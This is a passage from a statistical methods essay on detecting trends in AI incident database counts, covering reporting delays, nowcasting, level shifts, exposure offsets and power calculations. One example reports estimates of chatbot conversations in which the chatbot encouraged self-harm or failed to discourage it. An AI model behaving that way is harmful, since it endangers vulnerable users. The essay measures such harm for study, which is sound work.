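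Correcting the standard error for serial correlation doesn't correct for changes in the share of incidents that get recorded, because the standard error only measures uncertainty about the trend in recorded incidents. If collisions fall by half while the share that reaches the database triples, recorded incidents rise by 50%. A perfect correction for serial correlation would give an accurate interval around that 50% rise. More months of data would narrow the interval but not move it closer to the actual fall in collisions.

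Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that their analysis describes reporting patterns rather than true incident rates. They say that, without information about use, counts are likely to lead people to mistake wider use of AI for greater hazard. They recommend that experts read the incidents alongside the statistics. When they did this with the AIID entries for autonomous vehicles, they identified Waymo's arrival in California and Cruise's expansion and withdrawal. They already knew this history, so the exercise does not show that a panel of experts would have recognised the changes at the time. For deepfakes, there is no mandatory record to check the counts or the experts' interpretations against.

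## Adapting disease-surveillance models to AI incident counts

Only some of the assumptions in disease-surveillance models hold when testing for trends in AI incident counts. A stationary latent process can represent anything that pushes counts up or down for a while and then fades, such as a news cycle or a burst of editing. It can't represent a permanent change in what a database records, recent incidents that nobody has entered yet, or one event that appears as several entries. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem which forecasting methods from other safety-critical fields suit AI incidents.

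### Which assumptions hold

Barreto-Souza and Chan's corrected standard errors require a latent process that is stationary and whose values are almost independent when far apart in time. A temporary rise in press interest roughly meets these conditions. If the latent correlation between consecutive months is 0.7, only 1.4% of a deviation remains after a year.

A permanent rule change does not meet the theory's conditions. Suppose a new classifier permanently raises the expected count by 30%. A latent process whose shocks fade within a year could produce the same pattern only if new upward shocks kept arriving, so much of the rise will appear in the fitted trend. An analyst who knows the date of the change can add a step at that date to the regression as an explanatory variable, and the theory then applies again.

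Late reporting lowers only the most recent months' counts, whereas the latent factor, which averages 1, raises some months and lowers others. Disease registries correct for late reporting separately. *Annual Report to the Nation on the Status of Cancer, Part 1* adjusts all its US case counts for reporting delay before fitting trends. *Temporal trends and patterns for early- and late-onset adult liver cancer incidence* puts the shortfall for the most recent years at only about 4%. The registries' delay model also allows for later deletions, according to *A population-based study on incidence trends of myeloma in the United States*, and its correction factors vary by registry and year of diagnosis.

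AI incident databases resemble conflict databases more than cancer registries. The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED) is a record of political violence that people code by hand and update every week. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) compares copies of it downloaded every Sunday for 11 months. For the week of 17 June 2024, the copy from 30 June showed 445 events in Africa, and the copy from late December showed 870. Almost half of the events in the December copy were therefore missing from the June one.

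Analysts should remove duplicate entries before fitting any model. Duplication copies particular events, whereas a latent factor raises or lowers all the events in a month, so the two produce different variances as a database grows. Suppose a database averages 10 entries a month and each event produces four entries at once. The variance is then 40, the same as a latent factor with s² = 0.3 would give. At 40 entries a month, duplication gives a variance of 160, while the latent factor gives 520. A latent process fitted to duplicated data can therefore match the variance in the early months but overstate it in later ones.

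### One model with a term for each problem

The corrections fit together in a single state space model:

log μₜ = a + b·t + log Eₜ + Σₖ cₖDₖₜ + Zₜ

expected entries for month t in a snapshot = μₜ × F(age of month t)

The observed count is a Poisson or negative binomial draw with the mean in the second line. A snapshot is a copy of the database from one date, and a month's age is the time from the end of that month to the snapshot date. The standard algorithms for fitting state space models can handle every term, but most terms need data beyond the counts.

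**The trend, b,** is the monthly growth in recorded incidents that the other terms don't explain. It still combines changes in harm with changes in the share of incidents that people report.

The **exposure**, Eₜ, must be a monthly measure of use that covers the same places and systems as the incidents. It must also be proportional to real use, because it enters the model as an offset. Abraham and colleagues rescaled their deepfake index to run from 10 to 100, so it is not proportional. If the stock of deepfake software had grown 100-fold, the index would have risen only tenfold, and the other factor of ten would appear in the model as growing risk.

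For many harms no such measure exists. Exposure to scams would be the number of attempted scams, but as Mengesha and colleagues point out, attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed ones go unreported. For police use of facial recognition, they had to extrapolate from surveys that ended in 2020, and their estimates of the share of US jurisdictions using it in 2025 range from 25% to 56%. Any error in exposure growth produces an equal error in b, and recording more incidents does not reduce it. Without a credible measure, the analyst should leave out the exposure term and describe b as growth in the count.

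**Level shifts, Dₖₜ.** Each D is 0 before a documented change and 1 after it, and c measures the size of the jump on the log scale. The date should come from release notes, laws or editors, because an analyst who searches the counts for the most convincing jump will often find one by chance. The size is best estimated from a period when the old and new rules both apply to the same material. If an old classifier finds 200 incidents in a set of articles and a new one finds 260, c is about log 1.3 and doesn't have to be estimated from the monthly series.

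**The latent process, Zₜ,** covers temporary swings with no documented date. The analyst estimates its variance and persistence from the counts, and both estimates tend to be too low in a short series.

**The delay distribution, F,** is the share of a month's eventual entries that the database already holds. Estimating it requires either a reliable entry date for every incident or a series of dated snapshots. ACLED has a timestamp for each event, but Razakason and colleagues could not use the timestamps because any later edit overwrites them.

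### A nowcasting example

Nowcasting means estimating recent counts by adding the events expected to be reported late. In an invented example, every incident enters the database within three months of occurring. An analyst saved a snapshot of the database at the end of each month from January to June, and the table shows how many incidents each snapshot contained.

| Incident month | Same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Nowcast |
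|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 15 | 22 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| February | 14 | 23 | 28 | 31 | 31 |
| March | 16 | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| April | 15 | 21 | 26 | | 29 |
| May | 13 | 20 | | | 27 |
| June | 14 | | | | 29 |

The June snapshot shows 30, 31, 32, 26, 20 and 14 incidents for January to June, a drop that disappears after adjusting for incidents added later. Between each month's first and second snapshots, the total for January to May grew from 73 to 110, a factor of 1.51. The factors for the next two snapshots are 110/90 = 1.22 and 93/84 = 1.11. Multiplying June's 14 incidents by all three factors gives 29, close to January's 30.

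June's nowcast is much less certain than January's count. Even if the delay factors were exactly right and there were no latent process, a 95% range for the final June total would run from about 18 to 39. Entering 29 into a Poisson regression as an ordinary count ignores this extra uncertainty. Doubling a count doubles its mean but quadruples its variance, so the regression would give June about twice the weight it should have. It is better to keep the observed 14 and include F = 0.49 in the model as a second offset.

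Abraham and colleagues instead fitted their deepfake regression to the inflated counts. They multiplied the latest month's count by up to 5, which raises the ratio of its variance to its mean from 1, the value for a Poisson count, to up to 5. A factor of 5 also looks too high given their delay data. They report a median lag of one day since 2021, so about half of a month's incidents should be visible by the end of the month, which implies a factor of at most 2.

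Their lags also stop at the published report, so the correction leaves out the editors' own delay.

*Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) assumes that all events are reported within a maximum delay. That assumption is unsafe for the AIID, where editors sometimes add incidents from years earlier. Razakason and colleagues found similar late additions in ACLED. About 84% of events had been entered after 20 weeks but only about 90% after 100 weeks, largely because staff sometimes upload many old events for one country at once. The researchers excluded those uploads and analysed only delays of up to 20 weeks.

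An analyst of AI incidents can do something similar by counting only incidents that were added to the database within 12 months of happening. Every month then has the same amount of time to accumulate reports, and a search for old cases years later can't raise the counts for earlier months. The resulting counts are smaller and leave out incidents discovered late, such as harms first revealed in court.

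### Delays that change over time

Nowcasting assumes that recent incidents are added to the database as quickly as earlier ones were. Suppose the invented database really has 30 incidents every month, but a new editor starts in April. By the end of June, the database contains 95% of April's incidents, 85% of May's and 70% of June's, instead of 49% of June's. The old factors then give nowcasts of 32 for April, 35 for May and 43 for June. Following 21 flat months, these nowcasts produce false growth of about 7% a year. If the editors had become slower, the same method would produce a false decline.

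Changes in reporting delay also distort counts by entry date. If the average delay falls from six months to three over the course of a year, the database takes in 15 months' worth of incidents in 12 months. Entries rise by 25% that year and then fall back, even though incidents occur at a constant rate.

Reporting delays can also change when the mix of incidents changes. In ACLED, events with more deaths are entered sooner, explosions and remote violence are entered later than battles and protests, and the pattern differs between countries. In an AI database, vehicle crashes may make the news within a day, while harm from a chatbot may become public only when a family sues. If chatbot harms become a larger share of incidents, the average delay grows, and a model that uses a single delay distribution for all incidents will underestimate the number of incidents in recent months.

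The AIID's delays have changed for deepfakes. According to Abraham and colleagues, delays of several years were common before 2019. They recommend delay models that vary over time to handle changes in editing or regulation. Such a model needs enough snapshots to estimate delays separately for different periods and types of incident. A category with one incident a month has too little data for this, and the safest choice is to drop the latest months.

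### What the counts cannot separate

Even if a model has a term for every problem, it may be impossible to estimate them all. The hardest case is a level shift in the middle of a series, because it is hard to distinguish from steady growth. Steady growth of 20% a year and a single 20% jump after 12 months produce the same ratio between two yearly totals, so only the pattern within each year can separate them.

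A step at the midpoint has a correlation of 0.87 with a straight line, so adding it to the model multiplies the variance of the trend estimate by about 4 when months are independent. If a tenth of the series comes after the step, the variance is multiplied by 1.4. With 30 incidents a month for 24 months and true growth of 20% a year, the trend's z-statistic would average only 1.4 in a model with a midpoint step, even with independent months. With a latent variance of 0.1 and a latent correlation of 0.7, the average falls to 0.5.

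Leaving out the step would make the standard error smaller, but it assumes that the rule change had no effect. More months of data would also reduce the standard error, as would estimating the size of the step directly from material that both rules cover.

Media attention creates a second problem. More attention can bring more incidents into a database, which is a reason to adjust for it, but more harm also brings more attention. Abraham and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in Google searches for "deepfake" is associated with 88% more recorded incidents. Suppose deepfake fraud doubles and searches rise by one standard deviation as a result. Adjusting with their model would attribute an 88% increase to attention and leave only 6% for growth in harm.

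The estimate is also imprecise. Its p-value is 0.121, and the 95% interval implied by its standard error runs from a 15% decrease in incidents to a fourfold increase. An analyst can fit the model with and without the search variable, but neither version gives the trend in harm, because including the variable may remove real harm and omitting it may leave in growth in attention. Separating harm from attention requires a record that doesn't depend on the news, such as mandatory crash reports.

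### How much growth a series can detect

A power calculation shows in advance whether a series is long enough to be worth testing. This example assumes a database that averages 30 incidents a month and grows by 55% a year, close to the AIID's total and growth for 2025. It also assumes a latent factor with s² = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.7 between neighbouring months. The monthly slope is log(1.55)/12 = 0.0365.

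The naive standard error for 24 months is 1/√(30 × 1,150) = 0.0054, where 1,150 is the sum of squared distances from the midpoint of the series. In a long series, the latent process multiplies the variance by 18, which would raise the standard error to 0.0228 and give a z-statistic of 1.6. For 24 months the factor is closer to 12.5, which gives a z-statistic of 1.9. Over 60 months, the z-statistic is 6.3 with the long-series factor and 6.8 with the factor for a 60-month series.

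The percentages in the table are the chance of a significant result at the 5% level if the assumptions in the first column are correct. The table uses the more accurate short-series figures. Standard errors are calculated as if the expected count were roughly flat, which makes the 60-month values somewhat too high.

| Assumption about the counts | 24 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed line, independent months | z = 6.8, almost 100% | z = 27, almost 100% |
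| Fixed line, latent process | z = 1.9, 48% | z = 6.8, almost 100% |
| Fixed line, latent process, unknown level shift at the midpoint | z = 1.3, 26% | z = 3.9, 97% |
| Random-walk level with monthly steps of 0.2 | z = 0.9, 14% | z = 1.4, 29% |

Two years of data are therefore too few to reliably detect growth of even 55% a year. If the counts fluctuate around a fixed line, about 32 months of data would give an 80% chance of detecting that growth. Five years are enough to detect it even if the series contains an unknown level shift.

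Letting the level follow a random walk removes most of that power. With 60 months of data, the standard error of the estimated trend is at least 0.2/√59 = 0.026. Detecting the growth with 80% power would take almost 20 years of data.

The random walk's steps of 0.2 are similar in size to the monthly shocks in the stationary process in the second row, which are about 0.22 on the log scale. The two processes therefore differ mainly in whether the shocks fade. With steps of 0.1, the random walk would give a z-statistic of 2.8 over 60 months. Whether a test finds a significant trend in five years of rapid growth can thus depend on the size and permanence of monthly shocks, which are hard to estimate from five years of counts.

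The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the latent variance and correlation instead of estimating them.

### Comparing two periods instead

Mengesha and colleagues propose a simpler approach that doesn't require fitting a monthly model. The analyst defines a precise question, estimates total harm and total exposure in each of two periods, and compares how fast harm grew with how fast exposure grew. Incident databases usually supply only a lower bound on harm, but the main estimates can come from company disclosures, surveys, official records or experts.

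Each estimate gets an uncertainty factor u. A factor of 2 means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half the estimate and twice the estimate. A computer draws the four quantities many times from log-normal distributions, which suit positive quantities with multiplicative errors, and sorts each draw by the direction of its two trends:

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
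|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

A draw is unclassifiable if either trend is within about 5% of zero. A further adjustment moves more weight to "unclassifiable" when a trend is positive in some draws and negative in others.

Their main example concerns US conversations in which people seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that such conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell by almost half. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the method gives 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

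Comparing two periods of a short series loses little statistical power. In the 24-month example, comparing the two yearly totals gives a z-statistic of 1.7, only slightly below the 1.9 from the monthly trend. The method also shows the uncertainty about exposure and lets the analyst decline to give an answer, as Mengesha and colleagues did for cyberattacks on large financial firms, deepfake investment scams and wrongful arrests after facial recognition.

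The main weakness is that u does not come from a formal error model, so an analyst can make the same data look decisive by choosing 1.2 instead of 2. For incident counts, the analyst can calculate part of u from the latent process. At 30 incidents a month, the uncertainty factor for a yearly total is about 1.1 if incidents are independent, but about 1.5 under the latent process used in the power calculation. These values cover only random variation, and reporting bias would add further uncertainty.

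Drawing the four quantities independently is also questionable. In the chatbot example, Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so any error in exposure carries over to harm and cancels when harm is divided by exposure. The result is just the share of bad responses, which fell from about 60% to 33%. Those percentages come from OpenAI's figures for its own models, extended to all chatbots. Independent draws therefore add uncertainty about exposure that should cancel, while the largest doubt is whether OpenAI's figures are accurate and apply to other companies.

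Comparing only two periods also hides changes within them. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a spike followed by a reversal as steady change. It would also miss a rule change halfway through the second year, which a monthly chart might reveal. The method suits questions for which exposure data exist only by year. A monthly model is more useful when the series covers several years and the analyst has a good record of how collection changed.

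### A testing procedure

An analyst should make the first three choices before looking at the trend, because many of the choices can turn a non-significant trend into a significant one.

1. **Choose the unit and the date.** The incident date suits a question about when harm happened, and the entry date suits a question about the database's workload. Dates need care even in official reports. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template asks for start, end and detection dates without formally defining them. A field that marks each date as known, estimated or unknown lets the analyst check whether vague dates affect the result.

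2. **Freeze a snapshot.** The analyst saves a dated copy of the database, merges duplicate events and keeps both versions. Earlier snapshots make it possible to estimate delays. Without them, the latest months should be left out.

3. **List the known changes.** The list should cover classifiers, news sources, laws, editors and categories. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, describe an example in the AIID, whose editors began to tag official responses from companies in 2023. A series of incidents with a tagged response would appear to take off that year whatever companies did. They also found that the most active submitters are or were AIID editors, so a change of staff belongs on the list. Revised categories do too. Sidhu and colleagues warn that continual revision breaks comparisons over time, but that categories left unchanged can become obsolete and push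 most new incidents into "other".

4. **Fit rival models.** At a minimum, these should include a fixed line with a stationary latent process and a random-walk level with drift, each with and without the uncertain level shifts. If the counts vary no more than Poisson counts, a latent factor is the wrong model. Kong and Lund describe an alternative that turns a correlated normal series into counts with an exact Poisson distribution and a mean that can change over time. It also allows negative correlation, which an editing backlog could cause.

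5. **Run a parametric bootstrap.** For each rival model, the analyst sets the trend to zero, re-estimates the other terms and simulates a few thousand series of the same length. The simulated series should include the level shifts and the reporting delays. The analyst then refits the model to each one. The p-value is the share of simulated series whose z-statistic is at least as far from zero as the real one. For the stationary models, Barreto-Souza and Chan describe three latent processes that the analyst can simulate: a log-normal autoregression, a gamma autoregression and a squared ARCH process, whose correlation between neighbouring months must stay below 0.58. For a log-normal factor with variance s², the logarithm needs a variance of log(1 + s²) and a mean of minus half that, so that the factor averages 1. Because estimates of s² and the correlation are usually too low, the analyst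 should repeat the simulation with higher values.

6. **Report the range.** The result should include the growth rate, interval and p-value from every model that fits the data reasonably well, not only the most favourable one. If the 60-month database in the power calculation showed growth of exactly 55% a year, the stationary model would give a 95% interval from 37% to 76% and a p-value far below 0.001. The random walk with steps of 0.2 would give an interval from a 16% decline to 186% growth, with a p-value of 0.16. An analyst who prefers one of these should explain why the shocks to this database probably fade or probably last.
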